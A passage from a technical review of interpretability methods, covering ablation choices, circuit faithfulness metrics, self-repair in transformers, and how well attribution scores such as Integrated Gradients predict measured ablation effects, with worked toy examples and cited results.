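Li and Janson use gradient descent, starting from the mean, to search for $a^*$, the constant replacement that does the least damage on average. No other replacement that ignores the prompt can do less, because a random replacement amounts to a mixture of constants, none of which does better than $a^*$.

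They wanted such a constant because replacing an activation can do two kinds of harm. Deletion removes information about the prompt that the network was using, and only this harm reflects what the neuron contributed. Spoofing inserts false information, which may make the network treat the prompt as a different one, or may contradict the other activations so badly that the network enters a state that did not occur in training.

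A toy network shows how much of the damage can come from such contradictions. Let two neurons always be equal, at 1 on half the prompts and at 3 on the other half, and let the output be

$$F = h_2 - (h_1 - h_2)^2$$

On real prompts the bracket is 0 and the output is just $h_2$, so $h_1$ contributes no information that $h_2$ lacks. But setting $h_1$ to 0 lowers the output by 1 on half the prompts and by 9 on the rest, an average of 5. Resampling $h_1$ lowers it by 2 on average, because the new value matches $h_2$ half the time. Replacing $h_1$ with its mean of 2 lowers it by 1. The mean is the optimal constant here, but it still lowers the output because any fixed value must sometimes differ from $h_2$.

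Li and Janson found the same order in GPT-2 small on the name task. For the median attention head or MLP block, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as using the mean. By their reasoning, nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component came from the zero itself. They tested large components, so the fraction may differ for single neurons.

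Setting a neuron's output to zero does so much damage partly because, as Wang and colleagues suggest, later parts of a network may rely on a component's average output as if it were a built-in constant. If a neuron's output always stays between 2.4 and 2.6, the later layers have never received a 0 from it. Replacing the output with its mean keeps the usual level and removes only the variation.

Optimal ablation isn't the right choice for every question. In the gate network, both the optimal constant and the mean leave $h_2$ at its usual value of 1, so only zeroing shows that the output depends on it. A researcher who wants to find everything a network needs for a behaviour might choose zero, despite the spoofing. One looking for neurons that distinguish France from Sweden would do better with a value from another prompt.

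### Scores that change with the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured how much such choices matter. They compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same ablation procedure. The studies differed in the replacement value, the token positions, and whether they silenced nodes or edges. Silencing an edge changes what a node passes to one later component, rather than to all of them.

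Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit for the name task recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference with everything else silenced. They silenced nodes by replacing their activations with mean values, and distinguished between token positions. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with other combinations of these choices, and some gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Resampling gave lower scores than using mean values, and so did silencing the outside components at every position. Silencing edges gave higher scores than silencing nodes. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of edges at specific positions, and the version of the test that best matched this description had a median score well over 100%.

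The score also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after computing percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0. Averaging first gives 2.0 out of 2.25, or 89%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. On the real data, Miller and colleagues also found that computing percentages first gave substantially higher scores. Scores on individual prompts varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit with a good average could still fail on many prompts.

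Miller and colleagues argue that no single ablation method is the correct one. Their example is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which calculates what fraction of the characters so far are "x". One attention head uses only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Resampling the connection that carries them therefore changes nothing, but zeroing it destroys information that the head needs. Earlier researchers had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the true one, and three automatic search methods based on resampling had failed to recover it fully. When Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuit as the standard instead, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

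Both circuits are correct, but for different tasks. Zeroing identifies everything the program needs, including the positions. Resampling leaves the positions intact, so it identifies only what else the program needs. A claim that neurons are necessary is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the ablation.

### A necessity score with a control

Li and Subramani build the random control from stage two into their necessity score:

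$$\mathrm{necessity}(M, S) = \frac{\mathrm{acc}(M, S_{C^3}) - \mathrm{acc}(M, S)}{\mathrm{acc}(M, \varnothing)}$$

$M$ is the model and $S$ is the circuit. $\mathrm{acc}(M, S)$ is the fraction of held-out prompts on which the model's top token is still correct after the researcher sets everything in $S$ to zero. $S_{C^3}$ is the control, a random set drawn from outside the circuit with the same number of components of each type. With the empty set $\varnothing$, nothing is silenced, so the denominator is the model's normal accuracy.

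Suppose a model answers 80% of capital questions correctly. With its 50 top-scoring neurons at zero it answers 20%, and with 50 random neurons at zero it answers 76%. Its necessity score is

$$\frac{0.76 - 0.20}{0.80} = 0.70$$

If silencing the random neurons had reduced accuracy to 28%, the score would be only 0.10, even though silencing the circuit did as much damage as before. A negative score would mean the random neurons did more damage than the circuit when silenced.

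The maximum score is 1, but it can't be reached on some tasks. A model that can no longer work out the answer to a two-option question, but still picks one of the options, will be right about half the time. If its normal accuracy is 80% and silencing the control neurons doesn't change that, its score would be about (0.80 − 0.50)/0.80, or 0.375. The score also depends on which neurons are randomly drawn for the control, since they may include an important one.

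### The capital-question experiment

A set of neurons can do well on this test without contributing anything specific to the answer. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-0.6B, a small Alibaba model. The model answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". The metric was the logit of the right letter minus the logit of the wrong one.

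Yavuz chose 12 neurons from two layers. Six had the largest measured effects when zeroed alone, and the other six had the next-highest estimates from activation times gradient. Zeroing all 12 at the last token of the prompt lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers left it almost unchanged. The necessity formula gives about 0.27 when margins replace accuracies. Zeroing the 12 chosen neurons also lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions, and their effects carried over to rephrased versions of the original questions.

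Yavuz then replaced the same neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions. The margin hardly moved, whether the other question had the same correct letter or the opposite one, so the neurons seemed to encode neither the country nor the letter.

The discrepancy arose because the activations were large but varied little between questions. Their median size was 2.53, and they typically differed from their average by only 0.12. Zeroing such a neuron changes its activation about twenty times as much as giving it a value typical of another question. The margin depended on a signal that was nearly the same for every question, much as the gate network's output depended on $h_2$.

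The random control could not have revealed this. It rules out the possibility that zeroing any 12 neurons in those layers would lower the margin, but both groups of neurons receive zeros, so comparing them can't separate the loss of information about France from the loss of a constant level. A content-matched control can, because it keeps the same neurons at their usual level and changes only the question their values come from.

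Yavuz's result supports the claim that the model's margin depends on these neurons at their usual level, but not that they supply the fact that Paris is the capital of France. A researcher who had used only the content-matched control would have wrongly dismissed neurons that account for a quarter of the margin. The experiment was small, with one random group per question. It silenced neurons only at the last token, so other neurons or earlier tokens may carry information about the country. In a second experiment, on two-step questions, Yavuz did find groups of neurons where substituting values from other questions damaged the answer.

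### How self-repair hides necessity

A small effect is also ambiguous, because other components may make up for the loss. Wang and colleagues found this when they silenced the three attention heads that copy the right name to the output. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the circuit to fail. Eight other heads, which they called backup name movers, had taken over the copying.

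Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, remeasured the same circuit. Silencing the three main heads changed the margin by 0.28 out of 2.57. Silencing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the 11 separate effects.

Wang and colleagues suspected that this compensation came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might lead it to develop backups. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation when they found the same behaviour in a seven-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They named it the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

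Their experiment used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a player is known for. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the logit of the model's original top answer. In some cases a later attention layer contributed much more than before. Late MLP layers, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less. Around the middle of the network, these two changes together offset about 70% of the drop in the logit caused by the replacement.

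A component's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit. Its total effect, which ablation measures, also includes every later layer's response. If an attention layer adds 2.0 to a logit, and later layers compensate for 70% of that when it is silenced, the logit falls by only 0.6. Ranking layers by ablation could then place this one below a layer that adds 0.8 and whose removal later layers don't compensate for.

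In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested individual attention heads on ordinary text. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the later layers overcorrected, so silencing a helpful head improved the prediction.

Part of the repair, perhaps 30%, came from a step that involves no backup at all. Before computing logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a scaling factor that grows with the stream's size. Silencing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream counts for more. If the factor is $S$ before the ablation and $S'$ after it, and only this step responds, the logit changes by

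$$\Delta \mathrm{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\mathrm{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta \mathrm{DE}$$

where $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Take a logit of 15 and a head whose direct effect falls by 0.5. If $S/S'$ is 1.02, the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. If the ratio is 1.05, the logit rises by about 0.23. Rushing and Nanda observed rises of this kind when they zeroed a head in Pythia-160M, a small open model. Zeroing can change the size of the stream more than other ablations do.

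Backups are hard to find because they can look like irrelevant components. Suppose a main neuron $h$ is 1, its backup is $b = \max(0, 1 - h)$, and the output is $h + b$. Normally $b$ is 0 and the output is 1. Silencing $h$ alone raises $b$ to 1, so the output stays at 1. Silencing $b$ alone changes nothing because it is already 0. Only silencing both reduces the output to 0. Unlike the neurons in the earlier OR network, which were both active before any silencing, this backup is inactive until the main neuron is silenced.

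Gong and colleagues prove that a component's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model may not be enough to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. They instead measure each candidate's ablation effect with the main components working and again with them silenced, then rank candidates by how much the effect grows. In the example, the effect of silencing $b$ grows from 0 to 1, while the effect of silencing an irrelevant neuron stays at 0.

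On the name task, this method ranked a backup head above another randomly chosen head 94% of the time. EAP-IG, which is based on Integrated Gradients, did so 58% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. The new method needs a main circuit to start from, which attribution may be able to provide.

### Lesions in brains and networks

Neuroscientists encountered these problems long before interpretability researchers did. They have traditionally inferred what a brain region does from what patients lose when it is damaged. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* notes that lesion studies are still an authoritative way to establish causes, but that most of them perturb one element at a time. Perturbing elements one at a time would miss the backup in the last example.

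Recovery from brain damage raises the same question as self-repair. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* discusses whether a region was "necessary" if the symptoms last only until surviving circuits adapt. For networks, we can settle this by definition. A set of neurons is necessary under a stated ablation if the behaviour fails, so a set with a working backup isn't necessary, however much it contributes in an ordinary run.

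A brain can reorganise over weeks or months after damage, whereas an ablated network keeps the same weights and any repair happens within a single forward pass. *The Neuroscience Lens*, a guide to validating circuits, points out that ablation may overstate how irreplaceable a component is because the network never recalibrates around the loss. Patients often recover from brain lesions, so the guide draws too strong a contrast when it describes the effects of lesions as permanent. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) classifies the errors of damaged models using a test for aphasia, the loss of language after brain injury. It found that damage to MLPs tended to produce vague or formulaic text, but cautions against equating parts of a transformer with areas of the brain.

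Lesions can also make a component look more important to a particular behaviour than it is. Silencing a neuron that every task relies on will ruin answers about capitals, even though the neuron isn't specific to them. If such neurons are rare, a control that silences random neurons won't expose the problem. *The Neuroscience Lens* says that most circuit evaluations show only that damaging a circuit harms its own task.

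Neuroscientists use dissociations to deal with this. *Methods matter* explains that a dissociation occurs when a lesion impairs function A and spares function B. It becomes a double dissociation if a lesion elsewhere impairs B and spares A. The second lesion matters because A might just be more fragile, so that any damage would impair it first. Fragility can't explain both results. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the standard example, in which damage to Broca's area impairs producing speech and damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding it.

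Han and colleagues found a similar pattern in large language models in their 46-task test. Silencing the neurons for one language task lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4%, but by less than 0.5% in other domains. Silencing neurons for a physical reasoning task lowered accuracy by 16.0% on other physical reasoning tasks and by 4.1% elsewhere. Without the language neurons, the models made grammatical mistakes but reasoned largely as before. Without the physical reasoning neurons, they wrote fluently but reached wrong conclusions. Zero and mean ablation gave similar results.

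Li and Subramani summarise this kind of comparison in a specificity gap. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the drop in accuracy on task $A$ when the researcher silences task $B$'s circuit. With $n$ tasks, the gap for task $A$ is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

If silencing the capital circuit lowers accuracy on capitals by 60 points, and silencing three other tasks' circuits lowers it by 5, 10 and 15, the gap is 60 − 10 = 50 points. If silencing the other circuits lowers it by 50, 55 and 60, the gap is 5 points, and the capital circuit probably consists mostly of parts that all four tasks need. Li and Subramani found gaps near zero for some circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks.

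Even a clean dissociation doesn't reveal what a component computes. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* notes that double dissociation is traditionally thought to presuppose that the mind consists of separate modules, an assumption that many have criticised. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* tested the logic of lesions on a processor whose workings people already understood, by removing its transistors one at a time and checking whether it could still start each of several video games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped every game. Removing some others stopped only one game, but the paper says it would be "grossly misleading" to conclude that there is a Donkey Kong transistor, because those transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that aren't specific to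 any game.

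## How closely attribution scores match measured ablation effects

An attribution score is guaranteed to equal the ablation effect only if the network's output is additive in the activations and ablation resets each activation to its baseline value. Trained networks generally aren't additive, so researchers have to measure how far the two differ. They score parts of a network, ablate the same parts, and compare the scores with the measured effects.

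How closely the scores need to match the measured effects depends on what the scores are for. If they are supposed to estimate effects, silencing a neuron with twice the score should do about twice the damage. Correlation coefficients test this. Pearson's uses the numbers themselves, while Spearman's uses only their ranks. Both are 1 for perfect agreement and near 0 for unrelated lists. If the scores only have to produce a shortlist, the neurons with the largest effects just need to rank near the top.

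### Early tests on image networks

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance, the version of IG for hidden neurons, on Google's Inception network, which labels photographs. They studied its 5,484 filters. Each filter is a group of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of the image. For each of 100 ImageNet photographs, they switched off the ten filters with the highest conductance, one at a time, and recorded the drop in the logit of the predicted label. They repeated this with three simpler scores in place of conductance.

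| Score | Pearson correlation with the drop |
|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 |
| Conductance | 0.79 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 |
| Activation | 0.07 |

Conductance matched the measured ablation effects less closely than a score that needs only one gradient. Activation was almost useless as a predictor, since a filter can respond strongly to a photograph without much affecting the label. The correlations cover ten filters per image, so we can't tell from them whether the low scores of the other 5,474 were right.

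Conductance did well when Dhamdhere and colleagues removed several filters together. On average, removing the top 3.7 filters by conductance changed the label. Only three images needed more than ten, and none needed more than 16. When they removed the top ten filters by internal influence instead, the label changed for only five of the 100 images. They gave no matching figure for random filters or for gradient times activation, so this test doesn't show that conductance beats gradient times activation, which takes less compute. Conductance did beat it in a different test, which used a few filters to train a new classifier to distinguish five labels. With five filters, accuracy averaged 69% when they were selected by conductance and 57% when they were selected by gradient times activation.

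### Why single ablations favour the gradient

Dhamdhere and colleagues had expected gradient times activation to do well, because switching off one filter is much like taking a gradient with a large step. A short calculation makes this more precise. Suppose the output contains only first- and second-order terms:

$$F(h) = \sum_j b_j h_j + \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \sum_k c_{jk} h_j h_k, \qquad c_{jk} = c_{kj}$$

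The number $c_{jk}$ is the strength of the interaction between neurons $j$ and $k$, and $c_{jj}$ describes how the effect of neuron $j$ curves as its own activation grows. With a baseline of zero and all the neurons moving in a straight line, the scores and the ablation effect contain the same three terms with different weights:

| Quantity for neuron $j$ | Weight on $b_j h_j$ | Weight on $\sum_{k \neq j} c_{jk} h_j h_k$ | Weight on $c_{jj} h_j^2$ |
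|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of silencing it alone | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Gradient times activation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| IG | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Compared with the effect of ablating a single neuron, gradient times activation doubles the neuron's own curvature term but measures its interactions with other neurons correctly. IG halves those interactions because it changes the other neurons at the same time, though it measures the curvature term correctly. A neuron has one curvature term and possibly thousands of interactions, so gradient times activation will often be closer to the ablation effect.

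IG scores match ablation effects better when we silence neurons together than when we silence them one at a time. For example, if $F = h_1 h_2$ and both activations are 2, silencing either neuron lowers the output from 4 to 0. Gradient times activation correctly gives each neuron a score of 4, while IG gives each 2. But silencing both neurons also lowers the output by 4, which is the sum of the IG scores. The gradient times activation scores add up to 8.

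In a larger network, IG still counts only half of each interaction between a silenced neuron and one left running. When the silenced group is small, nearly all of its interactions are of this kind. For example, 50 neurons out of 10,000 form 1,225 pairs among themselves and 497,500 pairs with the rest. IG's advantage therefore isn't guaranteed unless the group is a large part of the network.

Shrikumar and colleagues tested groups of neurons in a network trained to recognise handwritten digits. In each of two layers, they found the 10% of neurons whose activations differed most from their values on an all-black image, then reset them all at once to those values. They compared the actual change in output with the change predicted by the neurons' summed attribution scores.

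| Score | Average error, layer 1 | Average error, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron IG, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 |
| Neuron IG, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 |
| One gradient times change in activation | 457.3 | 255.3 |
| DeepLIFT, default settings | 422.2 | 145.7 |

Neuron IG matched the ablation effects no better than a single gradient did, although even its ten-step version took about 40 times as long to run. Using more steps didn't help. DeepLIFT did better than both in the second layer, so the network had some structure that neither gradient score captured. With only its Rescale rule, DeepLIFT did almost the same as the gradient scores, so most of the improvement came from a newer rule called RevealCancel. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against generalising from the tie between neuron IG and the single gradient, since a single gradient fails when a neuron's effect has saturated.

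### Every connection in a model of fly vision

The most thorough comparison comes from a network small enough for a researcher to silence every connection. Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, studied flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's visual system. It has about 45,000 neurons of 64 cell types, wired according to maps of real fly brains, and its developers trained it to estimate motion in film clips. The model has 604 adjustable strengths, one for each connection from one cell type to another. Silencing a connection therefore cuts every synapse from the first type to the second.

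Dhawan tested two behaviours in ten trained versions of the model. The main one is how strongly the network's output indicates the correct direction of moving stripes. In the other, the stripes swap black and white as they move, and the output indicates the reverse direction. Dhawan replaced one connection's signal at a time and measured the fraction of the behaviour lost. Each test was run with three replacements: zero, the average from clips moving in other directions (the held-out mean), and the signal from the other behaviour's clip.

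IG raised all 604 connection strengths together from zero to their trained values in 20 steps. For the other two replacements, Dhawan built matched versions of IG in which the replacement signals faded out as the real connections faded in. A first-order method, also with a version for each replacement, used a single gradient from the intact network.

| Scores built for | Effects measured with | IG, correlation | First-order, correlation | IG, correct in top 20 | First-order, correct in top 20 |
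|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.777 | 0.900 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| Zero | Held-out mean | 0.122 | 0.190 | 8.8 | 9.7 |
| Held-out mean | Held-out mean | 0.565 | 0.884 | 10.1 | 13.1 |
| Zero | Other clip | 0.218 | 0.279 | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| Other clip | Other clip | 0.638 | 0.813 | 9.8 | 11.4 |

The correlations are Spearman correlations for the main behaviour. The last two columns show how many of the 20 most important connections were also in the score's top 20, averaged over both behaviours.

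IG's correlation with the measured effects fell from 0.777 to 0.122 when ablation used held-out means instead of zeros, even though the IG scores hadn't changed. The two kinds of ablation can rank the same connections differently. Suppose the output is the sum of two signals, one that is 10 and averages 9, and another that is 3 and averages 0. Replacing each signal with zero lowers the output by 10 and 3 respectively, while replacing each with its average lowers it by 1 and 3.

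Matching IG's path to the replacement used in the measurements raised the correlation to 0.565, still well below the first-order method's 0.884. The second-order calculation predicts this disadvantage, because the matched path changes all 604 connections together, whereas the measured effects come from changing one at a time. IG did worse on the reversed-direction behaviour, where its matched correlations were 0.385 for the held-out mean and 0.118 for the other clip. That behaviour was very weak in six of the ten models, which makes some of the measured fractions unreliable. But the first-order method reached 0.860 and 0.762 on the same measurements, so noise can't be the main reason for IG's poor result.

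Both methods were much better at finding the important connections. IG's top 20 included about nine of the true top 20 even when the replacement was wrong, while 20 connections picked at random would include 0.7 on average. In every row of the table, a connection from the true top 20 outscored one from outside it at least 91% of the time. Dhawan had predicted no more than 75% for the reversed-direction behaviour in most of the models, but the average was about 94%.

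Scores can identify most of the important connections and still have a low Spearman correlation with the measured effects, because most of the 604 connections have small effects and their order counts as much as the order of the large ones. Scores computed for the wrong replacement also misorder the connections with the largest effects. Among those connections, first-order scores computed for replacement with zero had a correlation of only 0.132 with the held-out-mean effects, compared with 0.783 for matched scores.

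### Good rankings that give large circuits

Dhawan also tested whether the top-ranked connections could reproduce the behaviour with all the others set to zero. A set passed if it matched the full model on at least six of eight clips, with roughly the right direction and strength and no runaway activity. Sets ranked by IG needed a median of 320 of the 604 connections to pass, while those ranked by the first-order method needed all 604.

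Scores that matched the single-connection effects more closely wouldn't have solved the problem, because ranking by the true effects also took a median of 320 connections. Those effects were measured with everything else working, but in this test nearly everything else was off. IG did better than the first-order method here despite matching the single effects less well, perhaps because it moves the connections together. The evidence for that is weak. Every reported size is 80, 160, 320 or 604, which suggests that Dhawan tried only a few sizes, so the smallest set that passes could be well under 320.

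When Dhawan replaced the other connections with their average signals on the same clip instead of zero, the search found much smaller sets. It found sets that passed in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. But 13 of the 16 sets contained no route from the light-sensitive cells to the output, so they couldn't have been processing the image. The averages contained enough information about the clip's motion to produce the answer, so the main comparison took its averages from other clips.

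A lenient metric with no upper limit was just as misleading. By this metric, sets of two to eight connections could keep more than 80% of the output on one clip, but some sets produced over a thousand times the normal output. The same sets matched the full model on at most two of the eight clips.

### Corrections to reasoning text

In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) compared IG with ablation on language models that write out their reasoning. They gave two models descriptions of ethical disputes, with or without a remark from the user that the author was in the wrong. They then trained a small module to add a correction to the residual stream at each token. The corrections were meant to make a model that hadn't seen the remark predict the words of a response as if it had, and vice versa. They used IG to give each correction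 a share of the credit for the module's success, then tested these scores by removing one correction at a time.

The test covered ten corrections per response: the five with the largest IG scores and five random ones. The median Spearman correlation between IG scores and measured ablation effects was 0.58 for Gemma-4-E4B-it and 0.68 for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Using each correction's size instead of its IG score lowered the correlations to 0.36 and 0.53, so IG added information beyond size.

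Comparing five high-scoring corrections with five random ones inflates these correlations. If the high scorers all had larger effects than the random ones, but the scores didn't predict the order within either group, the correlation would still average 0.76. Results of 0.58 and 0.68 are therefore what we'd expect from scores that separate large effects from small ones fairly well but don't predict the order within each group. When Im and colleagues included every token in ten responses, the correlations were lower, which they attribute mainly to noise among the many small scores. Their scores are also for a trained module's corrections, so they are only indirect evidence about neurons.

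Relevance patching did much worse, with correlations of 0.18 and 0.16, although it had beaten IG on neurons in the subject–verb agreement tests. This may be partly because Im and colleagues computed the gradients with no corrections in place, but measured ablation effects with all the other corrections active.

### Whether low scores can be trusted

The pipeline can also miss a needed neuron by scoring it too low. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, tested the low end of the ranking in five language models. They scored rows of the attention and MLP matrices, where a row is the set of weights that produces one output number, and set the lowest-scoring 30% to zero all at once. They measured the damage by perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

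| Model | Intact | IG | LRP | Mean activation | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.5 | 603 | 288 | 93,828 | 548,318 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.3 | 993 | 599 | 89,751 | 101,662 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6 | 98 | 830 | 139,874 | 762,286 |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.6 | 229 | 724 | 65,900 | 7.19 million |
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.0 | 135 | 514 | 188 million | 3.16 billion |

Rows with low IG scores were far safer to remove than random rows, but the models still needed many of them. Removing the low-scoring rows from Llama 3.1 8B reduced its average accuracy on eight standard tests from 67% to 38%, not far above the 32% measured after removing random rows. Removing only the lowest-scoring 10% reduced accuracy to 58%.

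Much of IG's advantage over random choice came from which layers it avoided. In one control on Llama 3.1 8B, Eswar and colleagues removed as many rows from each layer as IG had, but picked them at random within the layer. Perplexity was 1,301, much closer to IG's 98 than to the 762,286 for rows picked at random from any layer. The same control for LRP gave 459, lower than the 830 for LRP's own choices, so LRP was worse than chance at choosing rows within a layer.

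Mean activation picked out rows that matter, but it also ranked many important rows low. Removing the top 5% of rows by activation raised Llama 3.1 8B's perplexity to about 715,000, slightly more than removing IG's top 5%, while removing a random 5% raised it to only 101. But removing the lowest 5% by activation raised it to 4,175, compared with 13.3 for IG. The activation ranking was nonetheless more consistent than IG's, with a correlation of 0.994 between rankings from 8 and 128 text samples, compared with 0.965 for IG, so consistency was not a reliable sign of accuracy here.

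Eswar and colleagues didn't test a plain gradient score, so we can't tell from the audit whether integrating along a path, as IG does, was worth the extra computation. They also say they don't claim that the top-scoring rows are necessary.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested gradients, though not IG, in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They scored neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, grouped those that often rank highly on the same prompts, then ablated the groups. With gradient times activation, 9.9% of prompts had a group that was both necessary and sufficient within at least one layer. The figure was 6.3% for the gradient alone and 2.7% for activation alone, slightly below the 2.9% for groups with their neurons shuffled.

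A list of single-neuron effects can be a poor standard for judging scores, as one of these groups shows. Its six neurons make the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues silenced nearly everything else in the six layers involved and measured how far the predictions moved from normal, where 0 means no change. Removing any one of the six neurons left the distance at 0.06 to 0.07, about the same as with all six present, but removing all six raised it to 4.56. Scores that matched the single-neuron effects perfectly would therefore be close to zero for all six neurons.

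### Rankings on the MIB benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, judges scores by the circuits they produce instead of by single effects. It keeps the top-scoring components at a range of circuit sizes, silences the rest, and calculates how much of the metric $m$ each circuit recovers:

$$\mathrm{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

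Here $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, with everything silenced. Two measures summarize the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. CPR is the area under the curve (higher is better), and CMD is the area between the curve and a perfect score of 1 (lower is better). The two can give different rankings, because a circuit with a faithfulness of 1.3 raises CPR even though it behaves less like the full model than a circuit at 1.0.

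In January 2026, Arora and colleagues called EAP-IG and plain edge attribution patching (EAP) MIB's two best attribution methods. In their tests of relevance patching on Llama 3.1, plain EAP came out slightly ahead. Both methods score connections. A version of IG that scores whole components had an average CMD of 0.41, about four times EAP-IG's. This is a reason for caution in neuron work, where researchers often select components and keep all their connections.

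*Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) found a small advantage for IG in smaller models. It compared EAP-IG with plain EAP on GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 1B and OPT-1.3B, using two MIB tasks and a task about capital cities. EAP-IG's CMD was never worse than EAP's, and was usually equal or better by 0.01. The one large gap was on Llama 3.2 1B, where EAP-IG scored 0.05 and EAP scored 0.13.

More recent methods learn which components to keep. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) trains its scores on MIB's tasks and extends the benchmark to single neurons. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) introduces a method that accounts for interactions between components, and tests it on MIB's 12 combinations of model and task. The method's average CMD was about 0.24, compared with 0.92 for the circuits released with *Matryoshka attribution*. Those circuits did better on CPR, mainly because they overshot the full model.

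The method in *Slaying the Hydra* also beat a ranking by exact one-at-a-time effects on several measures. As in the fly model, knowing each individual effect exactly wasn't enough to choose the best set. These results don't show that the learned methods beat EAP-IG, because the comparison in *Slaying the Hydra* didn't include it. EAP-IG is a strong gradient method on MIB, but it beats a single gradient by little or not at all.

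### Using scores as a shortlist

These experiments support using IG scores to choose which neurons to test, but not to estimate how much damage an ablation will do. A quick estimate of single-neuron effects should usually start with one gradient multiplied by the change in activation the ablation causes. IG is worth adding when neurons may be saturated, because the plain gradient can then be zero even for neurons that have an effect when ablated together.

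The shortlist has to be long. In the fly model, Dhawan counted how many of the true top 20 connections were missing from each method's top 40, with the scores matched to the held-out mean. Across ten models and two behaviours, IG missed 127 of the 400 connections (32%) and the first-order method missed 72 (18%). Combining the two lists might catch more, because the methods make different errors.

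Im and colleagues used their scores in this way. High scores clustered on the wording of the question and on spaces, line breaks and punctuation, which few people would have thought to test. They then removed the trained module and swapped the original model's activations at those tokens between the two versions of the prompt. This closed 16% of the gap between the two sets of predictions in Gemma and 19% in DeepSeek, several times as much as swapping activations at the same number of random tokens.

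## Minimal sufficient circuits

Silencing a shortlist of 50 neurons can show that a behaviour depends on at least one of them. But some of the 50 may be unnecessary, and the rest may rely on neurons outside the shortlist. The third stage addresses both problems by silencing every neuron outside a set, then making the set as small as possible without losing the behaviour.

### Sufficiency on two neurons

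Let $M$ be all the neurons under study and $S$ the set to keep. The sufficiency test overwrites every neuron outside $S$ with its replacement value $a$ and averages the metric over the prompts:

$$F(S) = \mathbb{E}_x\, F\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(h_{M \setminus S} = a_{M \setminus S})\big)$$

The set $S$ is sufficient under that ablation if $F(S)$ stays within a chosen tolerance of the full model's $F(M)$. To test whether $S$ is necessary, one silences $S$ instead and measures $F(M \setminus S)$.

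The OR and AND networks from earlier, $\min(1, h_1 + h_2)$ and $\max(0, h_1 + h_2 - 1)$, show how different the two properties are. In each network, both neurons start at 1, and silencing a neuron sets it to 0.

| Neurons left running | OR output | AND output |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Only $h_1$ | 1 | 0 |
| Only $h_2$ | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The OR network has two minimal sufficient sets, $\{h_1\}$ and $\{h_2\}$, so either neuron is sufficient alone and neither is necessary. The AND network has only one, $\{h_1, h_2\}$, so both neurons are necessary and neither is sufficient alone. Silencing one neuron therefore breaks only the AND network, although IG gives every neuron in both networks the same score.

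A sufficient set may be inactive in an ordinary run. In the self-repair example, if we keep only the backup and silence the main neuron, the backup becomes active and the output is still 1. The backup passes the sufficiency test, although it contributes nothing until we intervene.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues saw that a circuit could pass the sufficiency test and still leave out much of what the model uses. They proposed three criteria for a circuit $C$. Faithfulness is the sufficiency test itself, and asks for a small value of

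$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

Completeness asks that the circuit and the model stay similar when we damage both in the same way. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, this gap should be small:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

Minimality asks that every node $v$ in the circuit matter in at least one situation. For each $v$ there should be some set $K$ of other circuit nodes for which this difference is large:

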